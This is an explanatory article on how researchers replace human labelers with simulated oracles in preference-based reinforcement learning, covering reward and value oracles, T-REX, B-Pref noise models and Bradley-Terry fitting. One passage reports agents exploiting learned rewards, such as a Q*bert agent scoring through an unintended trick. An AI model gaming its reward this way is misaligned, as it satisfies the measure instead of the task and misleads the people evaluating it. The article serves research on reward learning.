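# Simulating human preferences with a true reward function or an expert's value function

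## Learning a reward from comparisons, and why the human is simulated

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Someone has to write the rule that computes the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write it well. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead asks a person which of two short segments of the agent's behavior is better, and infers a reward from many such answers. The same approach, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard step in training chatbots such as ChatGPT.

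Much of the research on learning a reward from comparisons replaces the human with a program called an oracle. Researchers take a task that already has a reward function, hide that function from the agent, and let the oracle use it to answer the comparison questions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used an oracle alongside paid human labelers when they first scaled the method up to deep neural networks. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, still ran their main experiments on labels that a program generated from the task's own reward. Researchers who use an oracle must choose how it computes its answers.

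### Rewards, returns and values

An agent moves along a corridor of numbered cells with a goal in cell 0, so in cell 3 it is three steps from the goal. At each moment it observes a state (here, the cell it is in) and takes an action (a step toward the goal, a step away, or standing still). It then receives a reward, which here is −1 for every move until it reaches the goal. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance.

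The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, so walking straight from cell 3 to the goal has a return of −3. In many tasks, later rewards are discounted: a reward $h$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^h$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same walk has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The corridor is easier to follow without discounting, so we use $\gamma = 1$ from here on.

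A return describes a run that has already happened. A value function describes what to expect. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual definitions. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only after that:

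$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h \gamma^h r_h \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h \gamma^h r_h \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

The advantage, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, is how much better or worse action $a$ is than what the policy $\pi$ would do on average in state $s$.

In the corridor, the best policy always walks toward the goal, and its value in cell 3 is −3. A step away gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent in cell 4, where the value is −4. The action value is therefore −5 and the advantage is −2, which matches the two moves the agent wasted. A policy that walks toward the goal with probability 1/2 at each turn, and otherwise stands still, needs two moves per cell on average, so its value in cell 3 is −6.

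| Action in cell 3 | Reward | $Q$, best policy | Advantage, best policy | $Q$, coin-toss policy | Advantage, coin-toss policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step toward the goal | −1 | −3 | 0 | −5 | +1 |
| Stand still | −1 | −4 | −1 | −7 | −1 |
| Step away | −1 | −5 | −2 | −9 | −3 |

The reward is the same in every row, so it cannot be used here to distinguish a good move from a bad one, but the action values can. The numbers also depend on which policy's value function is used. A step toward the goal has zero advantage under the best policy and a positive advantage under the coin-tossing policy. No action has a positive advantage under the best policy.

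A segment is a short sequence of states and actions taken from a longer run. Its segment return is the sum of the rewards within it, excluding any that come later in the run.

### The training loop

In preference-based learning the agent never sees the task's reward. It trains on the output of a reward model, usually a neural network, which takes a state and an action and returns a number. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

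1. The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behavior and sends them to a person, who says which is better.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far, and the agent goes on training against the new version.

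The person watched two clips of one or two seconds each. They could prefer one, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and a pair the person could not compare was discarded.

Answers are scarce, so it matters which pairs the system asks about. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models to different random samples of the data and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Zhou and Biyik instead estimated how much information each possible answer would give about the reward model's parameters, and asked the question with the largest expected gain.

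Comparisons have to be collected throughout training because the agent's behavior changes as it learns, and a reward model fitted only to early clips is unreliable on later behavior. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. Another way to cover the range of behavior is to collect it in advance. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, sampled segments from agents at many stages of training, labeled them all, and fitted the reward model once before training a new agent on it.

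### From answers to numbers

A comparison says which segment is better and nothing about by how much. To get a numerical reward out of such answers, researchers need an assumption about how rewards produce preferences. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ for "the labeler prefers segment 1 to segment 2". Then

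$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

Suppose the model gives the first segment a return of 3 and the second a return of 2. The probability of preferring the first is $e^3/(e^3+e^2) = 20.1/27.5 \approx 0.73$. Returns of 30 and 29 also give 0.73, because dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, which depends only on the difference between the returns. Equal returns give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points estimating the chance that one beats the other.

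Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ so that it assigns high probability to the answers the labeler actually gave. The standard measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \big[\, \mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1-p) \,\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the first segment being preferred, and $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$ records the answer: (1, 0) if the labeler preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, a labeler who picks the first segment adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. One who picks the second adds $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training then pushes the two predicted returns toward each other and, if such answers keep coming, past each other. The label covers the whole segment and does not single out the step that earned it. The model can only work that out from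 many comparisons in which good and bad steps turn up in different company.

Because only differences matter, comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change any prediction about segments of equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. In a task with an ending, however, the constant can change the best policy. If 2 is added to each reward in the corridor, every move earns +1, so the best policy is to stay out of the goal forever. This change would not show up in any comparison between segments of equal length. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for a related reason, which is that the timing of an ending gives the agent information about what the task is.

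Zhou and Biyik use the 2017 formula but multiply the returns by a factor $\beta$ that sets how reliably the labeler picks the better segment. They also note that an answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, so a reward model may need thousands of answers.

### Why researchers replace the person

A single training run with a human labeler is not very expensive. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question, and a run needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

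A single run proves little, because reinforcement learning depends on chance at many points, from the initial settings of the networks to the actions the agent happens to try. The same algorithm can do well with one random seed (the number that fixes those chance events) and badly with the next. Researchers therefore repeat every experiment and report an average. Zhou and Biyik compared five methods, each in two variants. They tested each variant on 12 tasks with 12 seeds per task and allowed 60 questions per run, which makes 8,640 answers per variant. If a person had answered every question afresh at four seconds each, the comparison would have taken 96 hours without breaks. Christiano and colleagues faced the same constraint. Their curves for the oracle average three or five runs, while each of their curves for human feedback shows a single run.

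A human study also takes more time than the answering alone. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) asked volunteers for only 40 or 48 preferences per trial, on tasks chosen because they needed few preferences, yet each trial lasted an hour to an hour and a half. At the contractors' pace, answering would take about four minutes, so most of the session presumably went on instructions and waiting for the agent to train. An oracle replies at once, and a researcher can use it to test a small change to the algorithm without recruiting anybody. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for preference-based learning, call real human input prohibitive for this kind of quick evaluation.

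Another reason to simulate the human, which would hold even if people worked instantly and for free, is that nobody can look up a person's own reward function. When an agent trained on human answers behaves oddly, the algorithm may be at fault, or the agent may be doing what the labeler wanted. With an oracle, the researcher knows the true reward function and can score the agent against it. Lee and colleagues divide the average true return of the agent that learned from preferences by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. Where returns are positive, a score of 0.9 means the preference learner earned nine tenths as much as the other agent. Christiano and colleagues could not compute such a score when they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, because no reward function existed for that behavior, so they could only present videos.

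Simulation also lets others repeat an experiment and lets the researcher vary one thing at a time. Metz and colleagues chose it for reproducibility and scale, and generated five separate datasets of 10,000 segments to average out random variation in the sampling. The researcher can also set the simulated labeler's error rate, which isn't possible with a human.

These reasons justify starting with a program more than they justify relying on one alone. Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithm on people other than the authors. In much of this literature, most of the evidence therefore comes from the oracle's answers. Researchers in the field are aware of this weakness. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) adds a study with eight participants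 to its simulated experiments because simulated feedback misses the systematic biases in human judgment. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls access to an oracle "a limiting assumption".

### What the oracle reads

Kaufmann and colleagues use "oracle" for anything that answers the agent's questions, including a human labeler. In the narrower sense that matters for simulation, an oracle is a program that answers in place of a person. "Simulated teacher" and "synthetic teacher" mean much the same as this narrower sense, and *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) uses "scripted teacher" for a simulated teacher that strictly follows the task's rewards.

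Metz and colleagues contrast two ways for the program to choose its answers. A reward oracle adds up the true reward, which is built into the task and hidden from the learner, over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. A value oracle uses the value function of an already trained expert and prefers the segment that falls less short of what that function predicted at the segment's start.

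Metz and colleagues list the 2017 work of Christiano's group, Daniel Brown and colleagues (2019) and Wanqi Xue and colleagues (2023) among the studies that simulate preferences with the true reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses value-based labels instead, generating preferences between single actions from the advantage under the best policy, again through a Bradley–Terry model.

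The two oracles give different results in the corridor. One agent starts in cell 3 and takes two steps toward the goal, while another starts there and takes two steps away. Both segments have a return of −2, so the reward oracle ranks them equally. The value oracle, with the best policy as its expert, ranks the first segment higher because it wastes no moves, while the second wastes four.

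## Labels computed from the true reward

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used an automated expert to answer comparison questions without a reward. The expert judged each segment by how closely it resembled the behavior of a policy the researchers had designed by hand. Christiano and colleagues later computed their oracle's answers from the task's true reward, a method that works on any task with a reward function and needs no hand-designed policy.

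### An expert with a target policy

Wilson and colleagues had their agent present two short runs that started from the same state. The expert knew a target policy, hidden from the agent, and compared each run with what that policy would have done from the same start. It added up, step by step, the distance between the states and actions in the run and those of the target policy. Because the target policy involved chance, the expert used the expected distance, written $d(\xi, \theta^*)$ for a run $\xi$ and a target policy $\theta^*$. It preferred the first run with probability

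$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_2,\theta^*) - d(\xi_1,\theta^*)}{\sigma_r}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution and $\sigma_r$ sets how often the expert errs. With $\sigma_r = 1$, the value in the experiments, a run at distance 2 from the target beats a run at distance 3 with probability 0.84. Against a run at distance 2.1, its chance is only 0.54.

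The agent learned the target policy in all four test tasks: swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart, and keeping a bicycle upright. It needed only 25 randomly chosen questions to learn the handstand. On the car task, 50 questions chosen for how much the answer would change the agent's beliefs worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Wilson and colleagues used the tasks' rewards only to score the policies.

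The agent inferred the target policy by assuming that answers follow the formula above, and the automated expert used the same formula to produce its answers. The experiments therefore show that the inference works when its assumption about the expert is exactly true, but they can't show whether people answer that way. Distance from a target policy is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a run that reaches the goal quickly by a route the target policy never takes could rank below a slower run along the usual route.

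### The reward oracle

For a segment $\sigma$, write $R(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$ for its segment return under the true reward $r$. Asked to compare $\sigma^1$ with $\sigma^2$, the reward oracle gives the label

$$\mu = \begin{cases} (1,\,0) & \text{if } R(\sigma^1) > R(\sigma^2),\\ (0,\,1) & \text{if } R(\sigma^1) < R(\sigma^2),\\ (0.5,\,0.5) & \text{if } R(\sigma^1) = R(\sigma^2). \end{cases}$$

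The rule has no discounting or randomness, and it leaves out what happened before the segment and what would have happened after it. Christiano and colleagues also dropped the requirement that both segments start from the same state, because they did not want to assume they could reset the agent to any state. A segment can therefore be preferred because it began in a better state.

Suppose an agent playing a ball game receives a reward of +1 for scoring a point and −1 for conceding one, and its play is cut into clips of five steps.

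| Clip | Rewards, step by step | Segment return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, +1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B | 0, −1, 0, +1, 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The oracle labels the pair A and B (1, 0), meaning A is preferred. It labels B and C a tie, although B contains a mistake and a recovery and C contains neither. If clip C stops just before the ball passes the opponent, the label is still a tie, because the point is scored after the clip ends.

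A tie still affects the reward model, because training on it pulls the two predicted returns together. If the model predicts a return of 1 for B and 0 for C, the tie adds 0.81 to the loss. Equal predictions would add 0.69, the minimum. In Atari games where rewards are rare, Christiano and colleagues found that two clips often both had a return of zero. Such ties never made up a large majority of their data, which they attributed to comparing clips rather than single moments.

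This oracle's answers contain no randomness, although the Bradley–Terry model assumes some. A segment whose true reward is higher by 0.01 wins every time, just like one whose reward is higher by 100. This causes a small problem in fitting. Once the reward model orders every pair correctly, multiplying all its outputs by 5 lowers the loss further, because a predicted difference of 1 gives the right answer a probability of 0.73 and a difference of 5 gives it 0.99. More answers from the oracle would not stop the outputs from growing. Christiano and colleagues limited this growth by penalizing large network weights.

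### Changing the tasks to make the test fair

An agent that can't see the reward function can still infer information about the reward from other parts of the task, such as an episode ending early. The standard robotics tasks end an episode when the robot falls over or otherwise leaves a permitted range. Christiano and colleagues instead let the episode continue and added a penalty for leaving the range to the true reward, so the agent had to learn about the penalty from comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the agent. The oracle subtracted a penalty for endings in every game except Pong.

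An Atari screen also displays the score, so a neural network could read the reward from it. The researchers covered the score in all the games, as well as the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a driving game.

The robotics tasks raised a different problem because their standard rewards subtract a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints. A person watching a video can't see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. With the penalty in place, the oracle's labels would have depended on something human labelers could not observe. The true reward in these experiments is therefore a modified version of the benchmark's reward, and the scores are not directly comparable with scores on the original tasks.

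### How many labels the agent needed

On eight simulated robotics tasks, including hopping, swimming and balancing a pendulum, the oracle labeled 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons per run. Each segment lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. A quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start, and the number of new comparisons per step fell as training went on.

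On all eight tasks, the agent with 700 labels nearly matched one trained directly on the true reward, though its training was less stable. With 1,400 labels it did slightly better than direct training, even though the oracle's labels contain no information that is missing from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because the reward model also rewards behavior that usually comes just before high reward. If a robot tends to lean forward before it speeds up, clips that show leaning will have high returns, and the model may reward the lean even though the true reward depends only on speed. The agent then gets some reward for leaning before it has learned to run. Another possible cause is the bonus for varied actions that the researchers added when the agent trained on the learned reward.

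Christiano and colleagues give inconsistent numbers of oracle labels for the seven Atari games. One sentence gives 350, 700 and 1,400, the same as for the robotics tasks. But they collected 500 comparisons before Atari training began, report results on two games with "only 3,300" synthetic labels, and used 5,500 labels in their Atari ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time). They also compare 5,500 human labels with synthetic feedback that had 40% fewer labels, or 3,300. The smaller numbers are probably left over from the robotics paragraph.

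Results on the games varied:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward.
- In Seaquest and Qbert the agent got near that level but learned more slowly.
- In SpaceInvaders and Breakout it improved a good deal without ever catching up. Its Breakout score reached 20, or 50 with enough labels.
- In Enduro, random driving rarely passes another car, so an agent trained on the true reward had trouble getting started. The agent trained on oracle labels had the same trouble, and human labelers, who gave credit for getting closer to other cars, did better.

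Sparse rewards are a problem for the oracle as well as the agent, because clips without any reward all tie. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up on nine games. They used an oracle for most of their experiments, with up to 6,800 labels per run. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration before any reward, preferences alone produced no progress. The researchers then had the agent imitate human demonstrations first, so that it reached situations where comparing clips was useful. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

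### Removing parts of the method

In their ablations, Christiano and colleagues used 700 oracle labels and five runs for each robotics task, and 5,500 oracle labels and three runs for each Atari game.

Choosing pairs at random sometimes worked better than choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Ibarz and colleagues later found no gain from using disagreement and went back to random choice, which also made updating the reward model faster. Asking about all the pairs at the start of training did much more harm than choosing them at random, and it caused the endless volleys in Pong.

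On the robotics tasks, the researchers also cut the segments to a single step, and would then have needed significantly more comparisons to match the earlier results. But the best clip length depends on who is answering. A person needs some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to the clip. This doesn't apply to an oracle, which can add up 60 rewards as easily as one.

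In the last ablation, the oracle gave the total true reward of each segment instead of a comparison, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimizing the squared error. On the robotics tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, even though a score contains more information than an order. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards. If three segments have returns of 1, 2 and 100, predicting 90 for the third adds 100 to the squared error, while swapping the predictions for the first two adds only 2. The model therefore mostly fits the large return and may get the order of the small ones wrong. On Atari, the researchers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which largely avoids this problem, and neither method was consistently better.

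### Ranking whole runs: T-REX

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used the true reward to rank a handful of complete runs, without asking any questions while the agent trained. Its method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Earlier methods usually looked for a reward under which the demonstrations were close to optimal, so the agent was rarely much better than the demonstrator. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. An agent trained on that reward can then try to do better than any of the demonstrations.

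For the robotics tasks the procedure was as follows:

1. Train an agent on the true reward, save its policy at regular intervals, and record one run of 1,000 steps with each saved policy.
2. Sort the runs by true return and keep only the worst ones, for instance the worst nine.
3. Draw 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips, each pair from two different runs, and label the clip from the higher-ranked run as the better one.
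4. Fit a reward model to these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, and train a new agent on it.

The important difference from the reward oracle is that step 3 gives each clip the rank of its whole run instead of computing the clip's own return. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* states this rule as a formula: if run $i$ outranks run $j$, then any clip from $i$ outranks any clip of the same length from $j$.

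An inherited label can be wrong. Suppose run A stumbles at the start and then speeds up, while run B moves at a steady pace. Divided into quarters, their true returns are:

| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 10 | 30 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
| Run B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Run A ranks higher, so T-REX labels every quarter of A as better than every quarter of B. The first quarter of A is worse than any quarter of B, so 4 of the 16 labels are wrong. The reward oracle would label all 16 correctly. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy but accept this because the method produces thousands of training examples from a few runs. The 12 correct labels outweigh the 4 wrong ones here, but they would not if A had earned most of its return in one short burst.

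On most of the Atari games, the researchers also required that the clip from the better run start no earlier than the clip from the worse run. This improved their results, probably because later play tends to show more progress. In the example, this condition leaves 10 pairs, only 1 of them mislabeled. If A had instead run well until it stumbled in its last quarter, 4 of the 10 would be mislabeled, so the condition helps when runs improve over time.

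The same issue arises with scores. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) also describes a version that gives each clip a share of its run's score in proportion to the clip's length. With the true return as the score, every quarter of run A would get 25, including the quarter that earned 10. *TROFI* (2025) still trains a reward model on parts of ranked runs, then uses it to fill in the rewards of a fixed dataset.

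### How far T-REX got beyond its demonstrations

Brown and colleagues measured success on the robotics tasks by how far the robot traveled. The stages in the table differ in the quality of the demonstrations, and stage 1 has the worst.

| Task | Best demonstration | T-REX, runs ranked by true return | T-REX, runs ranked by training time | Agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, stage 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
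| HalfCheetah, stage 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, stage 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, stage 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, stage 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, stage 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, stage 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

With demonstrations ranked by true return, T-REX beat the best demonstration everywhere except in stage 2 of Ant, a four-legged robot, where the learned reward correlated less well with the true one. Brown and colleagues trained the agents on the learned reward plus the benchmark's torque penalty, the same kind of term that Christiano and colleagues had removed. They checked that the penalty alone does not make a robot move forward.

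Given 12 demonstrations per game, T-REX beat the best one in seven of eight Atari games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best scored 84. In Hero, a game of mazes and several competing goals, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. The T-REX scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of three training runs, whereas Christiano and colleagues averaged over theirs.

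An agent can also score well when the reward model has not learned the true reward. In Q\*bert the agent scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800, but the learned reward followed the true return poorly. The agent had found that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. In Pong the reward model rewarded long games without a clear winner. The agent lost by 2 points on average, which was still better than the best demonstration, which lost by 6.

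T-REX needs little labeling. Ranking 12 demonstrations takes at most 66 comparisons, while Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with runs by Ibarz and colleagues that used 3,400 oracle labels. But the main T-REX experiments used the true reward twice, to rank the demonstrations and to train the agent that supplied them. To see whether the method depended on such an agent, Brown and colleagues also tried recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. T-REX clearly beat the best human recording in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman.

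### Noisy rankings and rankings without a score

To test how accurate the ranking has to be, Brown and colleagues sorted the nine worst Hopper runs by true return and swapped random neighbors in the list. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs, or about five of the 36. This was a fairly gentle test, because each swap reversed only one pair, usually of runs similar in quality. A labeler who confused good runs with terrible ones could do more damage.

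They then ranked the robotics runs without looking at returns. A learning agent usually improves, so they put the runs in the order the agent had produced them, with the earliest as the worst. As the table shows, this worked about as well as the true ranking in most stages. The method still needed the true reward, because the agent had improved by training on it.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced a successor, D-REX, that produces its own ranking. D-REX trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds random noise to that policy, and ranks the noisier runs lower. Instead of using the true reward, it assumes that more noise makes behavior worse.

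Human rankings were another alternative. Brown and colleagues showed pairs of the Atari demonstrations to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and collected six answers per pair. They kept the majority answer and dropped pairs without one, which left between 54 and 59 pairs per game. The share of pairs on which the majority agreed with the true returns ranged from 59% in Enduro to 88% in Breakout.

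T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the workers did little better than guessing, its score fell from 587 to almost zero. But the workers' accuracy did not reliably predict T-REX's score. In Beam Rider, their accuracy was the second lowest, at 63%, yet T-REX scored 3,457, slightly more than with the true ranking. In Pong, they were 80% accurate, but the agent lost by 13 points instead of 2.

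A reward model can learn the wrong reward even from a flawless ranking of whole runs. Suppose a five-step run contains one useful action, worth +1, and four useless ones, worth 0, and ranks above a run of five other useless actions. Under the true reward, the returns are 1 and 0, so the Bradley–Terry model gives this ranking a probability of 0.73. A reward model that mistakenly gives +1 to each of the four useless actions in the better run, and 0 to the useful one, predicts returns of 4 and 0. This raises the ranking's probability to 0.98, so the mistaken reward fits the ranking better than the true reward does. Comparing clips within the better run would reveal the mistake, but T-REX only compares clips from different runs. With more runs, other pairs may correct the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a formal counterexample to the T-REX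 objective, in which a mixture of two actions is ranked above a third, and notes that it also applies to D-REX.

### What each kind of label reveals

For the first quarters of runs A and B above, the three ways of using the true reward give three different answers.

| Method | What the program reads | What it tells the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward oracle | The return of each clip | B's clip is better |
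| Inherited rank, as in T-REX | The return of each whole run | A's clip is better |
| Score, as in the last ablation by Christiano and colleagues | The return of each clip | A's clip has 10, B's clip has 20 |

Counting labels is a poor way to compare these methods. The 5,000 labels in a T-REX experiment with nine runs all follow from one ranking of those runs. Nine runs can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so the ranking carries at most about 18 bits of information. If there are no ties, 700 answers from a reward oracle can carry up to 700 bits. T-REX can work with so little information from the ranking because the runs themselves, which come from an agent at different stages of learning the task, also contain a good deal of information.

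More labels do not always settle which reward function is the true one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes what different kinds of data can establish about a reward function, and points out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data. For example, no ordering of equally long clips or runs can reveal the constant from the corridor. Scores can reveal it, because adding 2 to the reward of every step raises the score of a 50-step clip by 100.

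## Simulated labelers that make mistakes

An algorithm that learns well from the reward oracle's error-free answers may fail when the answers are worse, so researchers also degrade the oracle on purpose. Lee and colleagues put five kinds of degradation into one program for their B-Pref benchmark, and many later studies reuse their formulas.

### Five ways to degrade an oracle

When asked to compare two segments of $H$ steps each, the B-Pref program goes through these steps:

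1. If both segments have a true return below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the question.
2. If the two returns differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it answers with a tie, (0.5, 0.5).
3. Otherwise it gives each segment a score, $S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$, in which early steps count for less than late ones.
4. It prefers the first segment with probability
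$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[S(\sigma^1) - S(\sigma^2)]\big)}.$$
5. With probability $\epsilon$, it reverses the answer.

With $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ and both thresholds at zero, the program gives the same labels as the reward oracle, except on exact ties.

Step 4 is the Bradley–Terry model with a factor $\beta$, which some researchers call a temperature even though a higher $\beta$ means less randomness. If the returns are 3 and 2, the labeler picks the better segment with probability 0.5 at $\beta = 0$, 0.73 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 5$. The same $\beta$ can give very different error rates on two tasks, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If a task's designer multiplied every reward by 10, the returns would be 30 and 20, and a labeler with $\beta = 1$ would almost never pick the worse segment.

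Step 3 models short-sightedness. Suppose one segment has the rewards (3, 0, 0) and another has (0, 0, 2). The first has the larger sum, 3 to 2. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the three steps have weights of 0.64, 0.8 and 1, so the first segment scores 1.92 and the second wins with 2. Ordinary discounting reduces the weight of later rewards instead. Lee and colleagues chose to give later rewards more weight because a person may remember the end of a clip best. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment get about 65% of the total weight.

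The thresholds have the same problem of scale as $\beta$. Lee and colleagues solved it by setting each threshold to a tenth of the average segment return under the agent's current policy, so the thresholds rise as the agent improves. If a walking robot earns 500 over an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment earns 25 and the threshold is 2.5. The labeler then calls a tie when the two segments' returns differ by less than 2.5, or skips the question when both segments earn less than 2.5.

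Later studies have changed parts of this program. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five errors to a labeler that judges one segment at a time as good or bad, depending on whether its score reaches a threshold. This labeler skips segments at random, which only reduces the number of labels, whereas B-Pref's rule removes the pairs in which both segments are poor.

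A simulated labeler can also report how strongly it prefers one segment over another. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) use a scale from 0.5 (no preference) to 1. They intended the number to express how much better the preferred segment is, but their formula uses only that segment's return. If typical returns run from 0 to 100, the labeler prefers a segment with a return of 90 to one with a return of 89 at a strength of 0.95, but prefers a segment with a return of 30 to one with a return of 0 at a strength of only 0.65.

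### Random choice and flipped labels

Random choice and flips both produce wrong labels, but on different pairs. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which tests a robot-learning method on both, describes the random chooser as unbiased but noisy on close comparisons. A labeler that flips answers at a fixed rate gets easy and hard comparisons wrong equally often, so it produces labels "that no reward function can explain".

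For example, suppose segment A is better than segment B, B is better than segment C, and the labeler flips 10% of its answers. It then prefers the better segment in each of the three pairs with probability 0.9. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along such a chain. If A beats B and B beats C, each at 9 to 1, then A must beat C at 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. So no set of returns gives 0.9 for all three pairs.

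Flips make the reward model understate large differences in return. If 10% of the labels on an easy pair are wrong, the loss is smallest when the model predicts a probability of 0.9, which means a difference of 2.2, though the true difference may be 50. A model that predicts a difference of 5 has a loss of 5.0 on a flipped label and less than 0.01 on a correct one, so a few flips on easy pairs can account for most of the total loss.

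### The 10% in the 2017 method

Christiano and colleagues anticipated this problem. They reasoned that people have some constant chance of making an error, even when one clip is far better than the other. When they fitted the reward model, they therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, which changes the predicted probability from $\hat P$ to

$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.1 \times 0.5 .$$

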